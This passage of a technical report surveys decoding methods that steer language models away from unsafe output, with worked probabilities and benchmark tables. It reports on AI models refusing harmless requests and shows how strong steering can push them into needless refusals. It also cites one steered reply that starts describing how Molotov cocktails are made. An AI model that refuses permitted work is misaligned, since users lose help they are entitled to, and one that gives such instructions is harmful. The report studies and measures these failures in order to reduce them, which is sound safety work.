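2. Multiply each draft's weight by the change in its score.
3. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw N drafts from the current set in proportion to weight, with repeats allowed, and reset the weights.

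With yes-or-no labels, the natural score is the exact factor from the section on reweighting. This factor is V if the target is the base distribution given that the response is safe. For example, if four drafts from one prompt have prefix safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, their shares of the total weight are 0.49, 0.43, 0.05 and 0.03.

The usual test for step 3 is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 2.3, so the four drafts are equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted ones. If the decoder resamples, the most likely result is two copies of each of the first two drafts. The copies then diverge because the base model draws each continuation at random.

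*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) describes resampling as cloning some drafts and culling others. Too much cloning leaves all the drafts with the same opening. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores some variety by following resampling with Metropolis–Hastings moves, which rewrite parts of the drafts without changing the target distribution.

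An inaccurate prefix score does less lasting damage here than in token-by-token reweighting. At the last step, the decoder can replace the forecast V with the classifier's score for the finished response, so the final weights correct earlier errors in V. With enough drafts, the output approaches the target even if the prefix scores were inaccurate, but with few drafts, a bad score may already have removed every copy of a good opening. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) notes that provable guarantees with imperfect prefix scores had previously existed only for backtracking, which has to run one step at a time.

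### A detachable alignment module

Importance resampling can also work on single tokens. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) pairs a large base model with a small language model Q, which acts as a removable alignment module. The target is proportional to π(y|x)·Q(y|x), so in the notation used here, the energy is −log Q(y|x) and λ is 1.

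Training makes preferred responses more probable under Q and rejected ones less probable, while the base model's weights stay fixed. To write each token, the base model proposes several candidates, Q weights them and the decoder draws one. If the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exceeds 0.1, the decoder samples from the base model alone. This rule guards against a poor Q, but it also disables Q where it differs most from the base model, and those may be the tokens that matter for safety.

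Normalising at each token does not give the whole-response target, although the paper claims to prove that it does. The proof wrongly treats the sum over later tokens as independent of earlier ones. Suppose the base model and Q both start with A or B with equal probability, and A always leads to a safe response. After B, the base model continues harmfully 90% of the time and Q continues safely 90% of the time. The harmful response has a probability of 8% under the whole-response target, because the models' disagreement after B makes B itself less probable, but 25% under token-by-token normalisation. The method is therefore an approximation and, like a classifier that scores only the text so far, it chooses each token without accounting for what is likely to follow.

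The table shows how often GPT-4 judged a response less harmful than the preferred response in a human-labelled dataset, after a correction for length. DPO is a common way of fine-tuning on preferences.

| Base model | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on preferred responses | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 8B, after DPO | 73.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned on preferred responses | 61.0% | 67.9% |
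| Qwen 14B, after DPO | 71.4% | 74.8% |

Helpfulness also rose. But each figure is based on 300 prompts, so differences of two or three points could be chance, and the results also depend on the judge. For Llama after DPO, the gain was 6.8 points with the first judge but 0.8 with a second.

The module's clearest advantage is speed. The first token arrived after 0.31 seconds, compared with 10.14 seconds for Aligner, which rewrites a response only after it is complete. However, the two models must share a vocabulary, which rules out many pairs, even Llama 2 with Llama 3.

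### Energy-Based Decoding

Independent drafts waste whatever the earlier drafts got right. Energy-Based Decoding, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, improves one response by rewriting its ending repeatedly:

1. Draw four complete responses from the base model and score them with a reward model.
2. Make the highest-scoring one the current response.
3. Divide the current response into 12 blocks and choose a block boundary at random.
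4. Keep the text before the boundary and let the base model write a new ending.
5. Score the new response as a whole. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(λ(E_old − E_new))), and otherwise keep the current response.
6. Carry out steps 3 to 5 twelve times, then return the current response.

The decoder always accepts a rewrite that lowers the energy and occasionally accepts one that raises it. With λ = 3 and E = v, it always accepts a move from a violation score of 0.9 to 0.2, and it accepts the reverse move with probability exp(−2.1), or about 12%. If it accepted only rewrites that lower the energy, it would drift towards the lowest-energy text, like best-of-N with a large N.

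The acceptance test is an instance of the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. In general, the rule accepts a move with probability min(1, R), where

R = [p(new) × chance of proposing old from new] / [p(old) × chance of proposing new from old]

Let a be the text before the cut, b the old ending and b′ the new one. The target probabilities are

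p(old) = π(a) · π(b|a) · exp(−λE_old) / Z
p(new) = π(a) · π(b′|a) · exp(−λE_new) / Z

The probability of proposing a move from old to new is P(cut)·π(b′|a), because the decoder must choose this cut and the base model must then write b′. The probability of proposing the reverse move is P(cut)·π(b|a). In R, the factors Z, π(a) and P(cut) cancel because each appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The factors π(b|a) and π(b′|a) also cancel, because each appears once through the target and once through the proposal. This leaves R = exp(λ(E_old − E_new)), so the decoder needs a base model that can continue a given text but never has to compute the probability of a response.

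The three replies show why this rule leaves the target unchanged. Suppose every cut is at the start, so that each proposal is a fresh reply. Under the target, the current reply is the insult with probability 0.14. The base model then proposes the curt reply with probability 0.3, and the decoder always accepts it, so this move happens 4.2% of the time. In the other direction, the current reply is the curt one with probability 0.57, the base model proposes the insult with probability 0.6, and the decoder accepts it 12% of the time, so this move also happens 4.2% of the time. The same balance holds for every pair of replies, so responses that already follow the target distribution continue to follow it.

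### Where the practical version departs from the proof

The cancellation requires each cut to be equally likely before and after the rewrite. Wang and colleagues state this condition, but dividing the current response into 12 blocks breaks it whenever the length changes. In a 120-token response, the boundaries fall every 10 tokens, so the decoder might cut at token 50. If the rewritten response has 180 tokens, the boundaries fall every 15 tokens and skip token 50, so the reverse move is impossible. A simple repair is to choose from fixed positions, such as every 50th token up to the length limit, and to leave the response unchanged if the chosen position is past its end.

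Twelve steps may also be too few to remove the influence of the starting draft, which is the best of four. A late cut keeps the opening of the response, so it can't fix a bad one. If the start of the response is one of 12 equally likely cuts, there is a 35% chance that the decoder never tries a completely new response in 12 steps. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) adds more generally that this kind of sampling can be less effective when the target is complicated.

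The energy also has to be chosen carefully. Wang and colleagues measure rewards in standard deviations among the four initial drafts and set λ to 3.5. This puts different prompts on a common scale, which is reasonable for general quality but risky for safety. Suppose the drafts have violation scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. All four are harmless, but the last is at least two standard deviations worse than the others, so the decoder would accept a move to it less than once in 1,000 tries. Using v directly avoids this problem.

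### Quality and speed

Wang and colleagues designed the method to test what pretrained models can do before any training to follow instructions. Such models often continue a question as if it were part of a web page, and a reward model can give higher scores to drafts that answer it. The six benchmarks all measured usefulness, not safety. The main comparison was power sampling, which uses a similar procedure without a reward model and favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B-Base.

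| Measure | Unsteered | Power sampling | Energy-Based Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Math500 (mathematics) | 69.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.8% | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.3% | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Seconds per question, objective tasks | 12 | 477 | 128 |
| Seconds per question, open-ended tasks | 21 | 894 | 415 |

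The gains were largest on open-ended tasks, but other models gained less there. Llama 3 8B, for example, rose only from 1.5 to 3.9 on AlpacaEval 2. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters generally worked about as well as one with 8 billion, so the scorer can be small. Most of the time is spent generating text. The timings were measured on software without fast batching, and a production system would probably be faster.

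The main results don't compare the method with best-of-N. The method writes four initial drafts and then makes twelve rewrites, each of about half a response on average, so it generates roughly ten responses' worth of text. Best-of-10 would use a similar amount of computation and could write its drafts in parallel, while the rewrites must be done one after another. In the search over settings, the highest accuracy, 81.4%, came from the largest number of initial candidates, 25. The best choices of λ and of the number of steps each gave 79.2%. This suggests that plain best-of-N may account for much of the gain.

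Later work has extended the approach to models that take images as input. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) also rewrites text in blocks, using retrieved examples to guide the rewriting and a Metropolis–Hastings test to accept or reject each rewrite.

### Moving text downhill in energy

The methods above use the classifier only to score how bad a draft is. A decoder can also follow the classifier's gradient, as PPLM did, to find changes that lower the energy. This is difficult because text is discrete, so a decoder can't take a small step between words such as "star" and "idiot".

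COLD decoding (2022) replaces each token with a list of continuous scores over the vocabulary. It then applies Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the total energy, −log π(y|x) + λE(y), and adds random noise. The noise keeps the process from settling on a single lowest point. Finally, it converts the scores back into tokens, choosing only among those to which the base model assigns high probability.

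This last conversion distorts the probabilities. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, give the example of "water" and "beer" with equal energies. The continuous process visits the neighbourhood of each word equally often. But "beer" has close neighbours such as "booze" and "hooch", so some visits near "beer" are converted to those words, and "beer" itself comes out too rarely. MuCoLa, another method from 2022, moves to the nearest word after every step. It uses only the slope of the energy, not its value, so it treats two energies with the same slopes at every word but different values identically, and can't be correct for both. Du and colleagues instead propose discrete words with probabilities they can compute, and apply a Metropolis–Hastings test. Their corrected samplers produced more fluent text that met the constraints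 better.

### Simple Energy Adaptation

Yuan and colleagues' Simple Energy Adaptation builds on COLD. It starts from the token scores of an ordinary response and feeds them, as soft mixtures of tokens, into both the base model and a reward model. Gradients from the two models then adjust every position at once, and the method runs four versions of the response in parallel. In their tests, reward levelled off after about 30 steps. Finally, the method prompts the base model to remove repetition from the resulting text and complete unfinished sentences.

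The table shows the share of harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 requests. The base models had some training to follow instructions, and the last one also had safety training.

| Model | Unsteered | Best-of-64 | ARGS | Simple Energy Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.0% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.4% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
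| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The improvement is greatest where safe drafts are rare and best-of-N is weakest. On the safety-trained model, the number of harmful responses falls from four to one. Yuan and colleagues also forced responses to begin with harmful words. Best-of-32 became more vulnerable as the forced opening grew longer, while the safety of their method changed little.

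The source of the gain is less clear. Without the reward model in the energy, the one-billion-parameter model's share of harmful responses was still only 19.6%, compared with 66% without steering. The paper attributes this to the random exploration. The final revision may also contribute, since it gives the base model a chance to correct its answer.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a response took 5 to 9 seconds, depending on the settings, compared with 7 seconds for best-of-64. The method used up to 48 gigabytes of memory per processor, compared with 28. It needs gradients through both models and a reward model that works with the base model's vocabulary, so it won't work through an ordinary online service. The paper measures repetition but not fluency, and some of its examples contain errors, such as a steered answer that says reindeer "have a natural adaptations, for the snow and ice".

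### Gradients without continuous text

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) uses gradients while keeping real tokens throughout. Its method, DAB, maintains two sequences, the response and a guide. DAB first copies the response into the guide. It then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate which replacement token would most improve the score at each position, and draws new guide tokens based on those estimates. The guide may be ungrammatical, but users don't see it. Finally, the base model rewrites the response from left to right, with a penalty on tokens whose meaning is far from that of the guide token at the same position.

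Alternating between two linked sequences in this way is called Gibbs sampling, and the gradient step is a discrete form of Langevin dynamics. After several rounds, the decoder returns the response with the best classifier score. The output is not an exact sample from a target distribution, because the decoder makes this final selection and takes the top-scoring token at each position.

Pynadath and Zhang tested DAB on 20-token continuations of 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. BOLT, the closest earlier method, also biases the base model's token scores but adjusts the bias continuously. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a second language model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

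| Method | Average highest toxicity per prompt | Share judged toxic | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.266 | 10.2% | 0.67 | 38.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.269 | 7.6% | 0.69 | 58.0 |
| BOLT | 0.264 | 6.8% | 0.83 | 27.3 |
| DAB | 0.211 | 6.8% | 0.81 | 25.6 |

DAB made the worst continuations milder but did not reduce the share of toxic ones below BOLT's. Its text was about as fluent as BOLT's and much more fluent than that of COLD or MuCoLa. It also generated 23 tokens per second, compared with BOLT's 9.5, because its gradients don't have to pass through the base model's whole generation process. The twenty-token continuations are too short to show whether a guide sequence can keep a long answer coherent.

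### Requirements and costs

The last column of this table assumes an accurate energy.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Does it sample from the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished-text score | N responses, in parallel | No, it favours the lowest energy |
| Importance resampling | Finished-text score | N responses, in parallel | Yes, as N grows |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Prefix score and finished-text score | N growing drafts, with repeated scoring | Yes, as N grows |
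| Detachable alignment module | Trained small model with the same vocabulary | One small-model call per token | No, it ignores later tokens |
| Energy-Based Decoding | Finished-text score and a model that can continue a given text | Four drafts, then 12 rewrites in sequence | Yes, with many steps and independently chosen cuts |
| Simple Energy Adaptation | Gradients through both models | 10 to 50 gradient steps and extra memory | No, the conversion to text distorts it |
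| DAB | Classifier gradients and the base model's token scores | One gradient and one full rewrite per round | No, it returns the best-scoring response |

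## Setting the strength of steering: safety against fluency and helpfulness

Every steering method has a setting for how strongly it acts, such as λ, the number of drafts or a threshold. Stronger steering usually reduces violations but makes the responses worse in other ways. To choose a setting, a developer has to measure the loss in quality, and "quality" can mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of quality

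Fluency is how natural the text reads. Researchers often measure it by perplexity, which they compute from the probabilities that a second language model assigns to the text's tokens. For n tokens, perplexity is the nth root of 1 divided by the product of those probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.0025 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5. This means the second model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.5 equally likely tokens.

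Helpfulness is whether the response does what the user asked, and another language model usually judges it. Similarity to the base model's answer can be measured by the KL divergence between the steered and base models' distributions, or by how close two individual responses are in meaning. The fourth measure is how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

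These measures can disagree. A polite refusal is fluent but useless, and a good answer in new words has low similarity.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluency. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and three methods that shift a model's internal activations in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had no correlation with a language-model judge's fluency scores. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it has low perplexity even when it is nonsense, as when one steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Fine-tuned models often wrote vivid, unusual prose with high perplexity.

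A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with judged fluency at 0.81. It mainly detects repetition, and Macocco and colleagues doubt it would pick up subtler damage. It also falls as texts get longer, so it is only useful for comparing responses of similar length.

### What goes wrong as λ rises

Under the exp(λV) rule, a token with a base probability of 0.001 becomes more likely than one with a probability of 0.5 when λ times the difference in V exceeds 6.2. This takes a difference of 0.62 at λ = 10 but only 0.062 at λ = 100, which is within the error of most scorers. Noise in the scorer can then determine which words are chosen, and fluency suffers.

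The effect of strength isn't steady either. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a method that adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a model's activations. It proves, for a simplified model, that the probability of most tokens rises with strength to a peak, then falls. Experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions. The exp(λV) rule behaves the same way, because a token gains probability only while its V is above the current average, and the average rises with λ. In the earlier three-token example, the uncertain token is most likely at about λ = 1 and has nearly disappeared by λ = 10. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so the same λ can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

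*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much the best strength can vary. The method adjusts the model's next-token scores to favor a certain writing style. With the style of *Don Quixote*, perplexity improved from 43.4 to 21.1 at a strength of 0.1 but exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. With a corpus of scientific writing, it was already above 6,000 at 0.15.

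Helpfulness falls and unnecessary refusals rise because the safest continuation is often a vague one. Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn, and the base model starts to refuse with probability 0.02. V is 0.999 after the refusal's opening and 0.97 after the answer's opening. At λ = 100, the exp(λV) rule raises the chance of a refusal from 2% to 27%. The exact rule raises it to only 2.1% at any strength, because it can't favour one token over another by more than the ratio of their V scores. Errors in V can still cause refusals under the exact rule. If the scorer mistakenly gives the answer 0.3, the chance of a refusal can reach 6%.

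Similarity to the base model falls more predictably, because the KL divergence of the target distribution never decreases as λ rises.

### Why one average hides the damage

Suppose the base model responds safely to 860 of 1,000 prompts. One steering method fixes 100 of the 140 unsafe responses but makes 40 safe ones unsafe. Another fixes 60 and makes no safe ones unsafe. Both methods have the same average safety, 920 safe responses out of 1,000, but the first gives unsafe responses to 40 prompts that the base model handled safely.

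Einbinder and colleagues told their helpfulness judge to count instructions for a crime as helpful and a refusal or a legal alternative as unhelpful. This is a reasonable way to measure compliance, but it lowers the average helpfulness score whenever steering successfully deflects a harmful request. A drop in the average could therefore mean that steering damaged ordinary answers or that it worked as intended. A developer can tell these apart by separately scoring the prompts to which the base model already responded safely.

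### Value-filtered decoding

Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues introduced in 2026, aims to leave safe responses alone. It forbids every next token whose prefix safety score V is below a threshold c and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest:

new probability = π(token) / Z_c if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z_c is the total base probability of the allowed tokens. In the three-token example, the base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the V scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With c = 0.4, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Of all the distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, log(1/Z_c), which is 0.69 nats here.

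That is a large change for a single token. FUDGE's rule reaches almost the same average V, 0.64 instead of 0.66, with a divergence of only 0.34. The filter has the advantage of acting less often. If the three scores were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the filter would change nothing, while a soft reweighting rule would still shift some probability.

The decoder draws up to K tokens from the base model and keeps the first one that passes, so it doesn't need to score the whole vocabulary. If none passes, it uses the highest-scoring candidate. Einbinder and colleagues set K to 40 in their main tests. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 5%, all 40 draws fail 13% of the time.

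With a perfect V and unlimited draws, even a threshold of c = 0.01 would make every finished response safe, as long as some first token passes. The V of a prefix is the average of V over the possible next tokens, so a prefix that passes always has at least one continuation that passes. At the last token, V is either 1 or 0, and any positive c forbids the 0. The choice of c would therefore determine only how early the filter acts. Einbinder and colleagues prove the weaker result that the safety rate is at least c and at least the base model's. In practice, a higher c helps because a learned V contains errors and may not detect a violation until it is too late.

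The filter preserves the base model's proportions at each token, but not over whole responses. In the earlier two-token example, half of the responses start with A and are safe, and the half that start with B are equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With c = 0.4, the filter leaves A at 0.5 and raises the safe B response from 0.25 to 0.5, whereas the base distribution conditional on safety would give them 0.67 and 0.33. However, the filter redirects only the runs that were about to become unsafe, so responses that were already safe don't change.

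A soft rule can also leave safe prefixes alone if λ varies from token to token. In an appendix, Einbinder and colleagues describe a version in which λ is zero when the average V of the next token is at least c, and otherwise just large enough to raise the average to c. In the three-token example, the average is 0.38, and raising it to 0.5 takes a λ of about 1.15. Their experiments used a fixed λ for the soft rule, so they don't show how well this version works.

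### A bound on unnecessary interventions

An unnecessary intervention occurs when V drops below c on the way to a response that would have ended safely. For example, an answer about medicines might name a dangerous dose just before warning against it. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with a perfect V, the chance of intervening on a safe response is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

where p is the chance that the base model answers the prompt safely, and the average is over safe responses. Their proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits how often a gambler's winnings in a fair game can reach a high level. Simple counting gives the same result.

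For a prompt with p = 0.9, 900 of 1,000 responses are safe and 100 are unsafe. In some of these responses, V drops below c = 0.2 at some point. When V first drops below 0.2, less than 20% of the possible endings are safe, so the responses in which this happens include at most one safe response for every four unsafe ones. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, at most 25 safe ones are affected, or 2.8% of the 900. At p = 0.5, the bound is 125 of the 500 safe responses, or 25%. At p = 0.1, the bound is 225%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

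For a mixture of prompts, the average in the formula equals the overall unsafe rate divided by the overall safe rate. If the base model is safe 86% of the time, the bound at c = 0.2 is 0.25 × 0.14/0.86, or 4.1%.

### Calibrating a learned score

The counting argument fails for a learned score. If the scorer gives 0.15 to prefixes that end safely 60% of the time, most responses whose score falls below c = 0.2 may be safe.

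Errors of this kind are likely. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the average gap between predicted and actual safety rates was 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the dataset and the position in the response. This is about as large as the threshold in the example. Part of the gap comes from their training method, which gave each unsafe response more than twice the weight of a safe one because unsafe responses were rare. That weighting alone would make the probe predict about 0.79 when the true V is 0.9. The probe still ranked responses well, scoring a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one roughly 95% of the time.

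Good ranking is enough if the developer sets the threshold from data. Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control, a technique that turns any score into a rule with a guaranteed error rate:

1. Sample responses from the base model to prompts that were not used in training, and keep the n safe ones.
2. Record the lowest score that each response reaches at any token.
3. Choose the acceptable rate of unnecessary interventions, α.
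4. Multiply n + 1 by α, round down and subtract 1. Set c as high as possible without letting more than this number of responses fall below it.

With 860 safe responses and α = 0.05, at most 42 may have a lowest score below c. The filter then has at most a 5% probability of intervening on a new safe response, however inaccurate the scorer is. In the experiments, the observed rate closely followed α. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies the same technique to other losses, including accuracy, cost and delay, so a developer might also use it to limit losses in helpfulness.

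The guarantee has three limitations. It assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It also covers only the average over all prompts, so a 5% intervention rate could mean 1% on cooking questions and 30% on medical ones. Finally, it limits how often the filter intervenes but does not limit violations. With a poor scorer, the threshold must be very low to stay within the limit, and the filter then does little for safety.

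### How well the filter works

Einbinder and colleagues tested base models from Mistral, Meta and Google on three datasets of conversations. They trained each probe on 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 responses each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model both supplied the safety labels for training and judged the steered outputs, so the results partly measure how well the probes learned to predict that model's labels. The researchers checked 280 responses and agreed with Llama's safety labels on 91% of them.

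The table shows the results on HH-RLHF with K = 40. The unsteered model was harmless 84% of the time.

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged responses | Responses needing the fallback | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 0.5% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 4.5% | 62 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 9.5% | 57 |
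| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 68% | 45 |

The strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, α = 0.05, gave no measurable gain in safety. A gain of about ten points required α = 0.45, which allows the filter to alter almost half of the safe responses, far more than the few percent predicted in theory for a perfect V. Raising α from 0.65 to 0.85 did not improve safety, and at 0.85 the decoder had to use the fallback in most responses.

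Filtering can change a response for better or worse. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model began to give advice on planning a heist, while the filtered version switched to advice on collecting jewellery. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history, while the filtered version condemned them but then began to describe how they are made.

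With the same scorer, the filter gave responses much closer to the base model's than ARGS, controlled decoding or a token-level version of CARDS did. Its balance between safety and helpfulness was similar or slightly better on two datasets and no better on the third. When Einbinder and colleagues analysed safe and unsafe outputs separately, the other methods lost safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model on the safe outputs, while the filter lost little. The methods performed about equally on the unsafe outputs.

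The similarity comparison is biased towards the filter, however. The filter keeps the base model's sample whenever that sample passes, so many responses stay identical word for word. The other methods changed every response, but they sample tokens differently, and even two unsteered responses to the same prompt usually differ. Comparing KL divergences would show more clearly how much each method changes the model's output distribution.

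### The noise test

In theory, the filter should tolerate errors in V better than the exp(λV) rule when few tokens have scores near the threshold c, because an error changes the filter's output only if it moves a token across c. If every score could be wrong by up to 0.1, the exp(λV) rule could shift up to 46% of the probability at λ = 10, but only 1% at λ = 0.2. Small errors can also change the filter's output a lot. In the three-token example with c = 0.45, an error of just over 0.05 removes the uncertain token and shifts 60% of the probability to the safe one.

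To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores during decoding, with a standard deviation of up to twice the scores' normal variation within a response. The table shows the share of harmless responses.

| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
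| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. But it was already ahead without noise, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it lost six points while controlled decoding lost none. On HH-RLHF, the initial gap of three points is about the size of its standard error. Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, where noise should in theory do little harm. The test shows that the filter remained useful with a noisy scorer, but gives little evidence that noise harms it less. Noise also makes V fall below c more often, which probably leads the filter to alter more safe responses, but the test measured only harmlessness.

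### Toxicity against perplexity

A trade-off curve shows how much fluency or helpfulness is lost at each setting. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, provide enough data to draw one for their method, SASA. SASA classifies text using the base model's hidden states, so it needs no separate scoring model. Ko and colleagues ran two million human-rated comments through the base model and calculated a flat boundary between the toxic and non-toxic ones. For each candidate token, SASA measures how far the resulting text would be on the non-toxic side. It converts these distances to scores that sum to one and adds β times each score to the token's logit. This is the exponential rule again, with β as λ and a score for the text so far in place of V. In one example, where the prompt ended with "I wish you", SASA reduced the probability of "die"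 from 0.03 to 0.003.

The table compares SASA with reward-augmented decoding on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The base model is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Toxicity is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

| Strength | SASA: toxicity | SASA: perplexity | Reward-augmented: toxicity | Reward-augmented: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 5.28 | 0.87 | 5.28 |
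| 10 | 0.83 | 5.72 | 0.84 | 5.33 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 6.75 | 0.76 | 5.59 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 7.03 | 0.68 | 5.92 |
| 300 | 0.44 | 7.17 | 0.55 | 6.86 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 7.20 | 0.48 | 7.33 |

SASA has lower toxicity in every row, but the same strength setting produces stronger steering in SASA, so it makes more sense to compare the methods at equal perplexity. Reward-augmented decoding reaches a toxicity of 0.76 at a perplexity of 5.59, while SASA has a toxicity of 0.83 at 5.72. SASA is better only at perplexities above about 7. Reward-augmented decoding is therefore the better choice here for mild steering, and SASA for strong steering. With the newer, instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, SASA did much better at a perplexity of about 7.4, with a toxicity of 0.28 compared with 0.41 for reward-augmented decoding.

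Ko and colleagues also tried banning 403 offensive words. Combined with SASA at its highest strength, the ban cut toxicity from 0.43 to 0.18 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. The ban applies regardless of context, so the model has to choose another word even where a banned word was almost certain to come next.

These continuations were at most 20 tokens long, and Perspective API, a public online tool, scored their toxicity. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, anyone who wants to compare a new method with these curves will have to rescore all the text with another classifier.

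### Refusals of harmless requests

A toxicity curve doesn't show unnecessary refusals, because a refusal is fluent and non-toxic. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce these refusals directly in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*. Their method, Energy Landscape Steering, assigns an energy to the base model's hidden states instead of to its text. They collected hidden states from responses to 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They labeled the states good if the response was a helpful answer to a harmless prompt or a refusal of a harmful one, and bad if it was an unnecessary refusal or a harmful answer. They then trained small networks to give good states low energy and bad states high energy.

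At each token, the decoder moves the hidden state h a small step downhill in energy:

new h = h − η × (gradient of the energy at h)

Here η is the steering strength. The method changes the model's internal computation instead of reweighting its output, so it doesn't sample from the target distribution described in this report's opening section.

The table shows how often each model answered harmless requests that sound risky (OR-Bench-Hard) and harmful requests (JailbreakBench).

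| Model | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, steered | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 82.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% | 78.4% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.5% | 97.2% | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 80.6% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1% | 84.8% | 14% | 10% |

The gains are large for the two Llama models, which refused many harmless requests, and small for the Qwen models. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, and the average response from Llama 3.1 took 1.65 seconds instead of 1.60. By contrast, a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) cut Llama 3.1's harmful answers from 10% to 3% but also cut its answers to harmless requests from 57.3% to 41.0%.

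Jiang and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". The search counts evasive responses without those phrases as answers, and helpful responses that open with a sympathetic "I'm sorry" as refusals. They labelled the training data the same way, so the method may partly have learned to avoid the phrases. The evidence that safety held up is also limited, because JailbreakBench has only 100 requests.

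The best strength varied widely between models. A search on separate development data led to η = 0.1 with three steps per token for Llama 3.1, and η = 0.95 with twelve steps for Llama 2, so a developer can't simply copy a setting from one model to another. The choice of training labels is easier to reuse. A developer who trains a prefix scorer can also label unnecessary refusals as violations, so that stronger steering no longer rewards them.

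### Choosing λ or c

The following procedure applies to most of the methods in this report.

1. Collect three sets of prompts: ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. Set aside part of each for a final test.
2. Generate unsteered responses and have a judge other than the steering classifier label them safe or unsafe.
3. Before looking at any steered results, decide how much damage is acceptable. For example, helpfulness on prompts with safe unsteered responses may fall by at most two points, and refusals of harmless requests may rise by at most one.
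4. Generate responses at five or more strengths, including zero. For a value filter, vary α and calibrate c for each value, because the same c means different things with different scorers.
5. At each strength, measure violations, helpfulness, unnecessary refusals and fluency. Report separately how many unsafe responses became safe and how many safe ones became unsafe. Check fluency with both perplexity and a measure of repetition, and read some of the responses.
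6. Plot violations against each kind of damage. Choose the weakest setting that meets the safety goal and stays within every limit.
7. Run the chosen setting on the prompts set aside at the start, since the best of several results on the same prompts is partly luck.

With yes-or-no labels, the exact rule's target distribution multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by exp(−λ), which gives a simple first guess for λ. For example, reducing a prompt's unsafe rate from 14% to 2% requires a λ of about 2.1. An imperfect scorer usually requires a larger λ.

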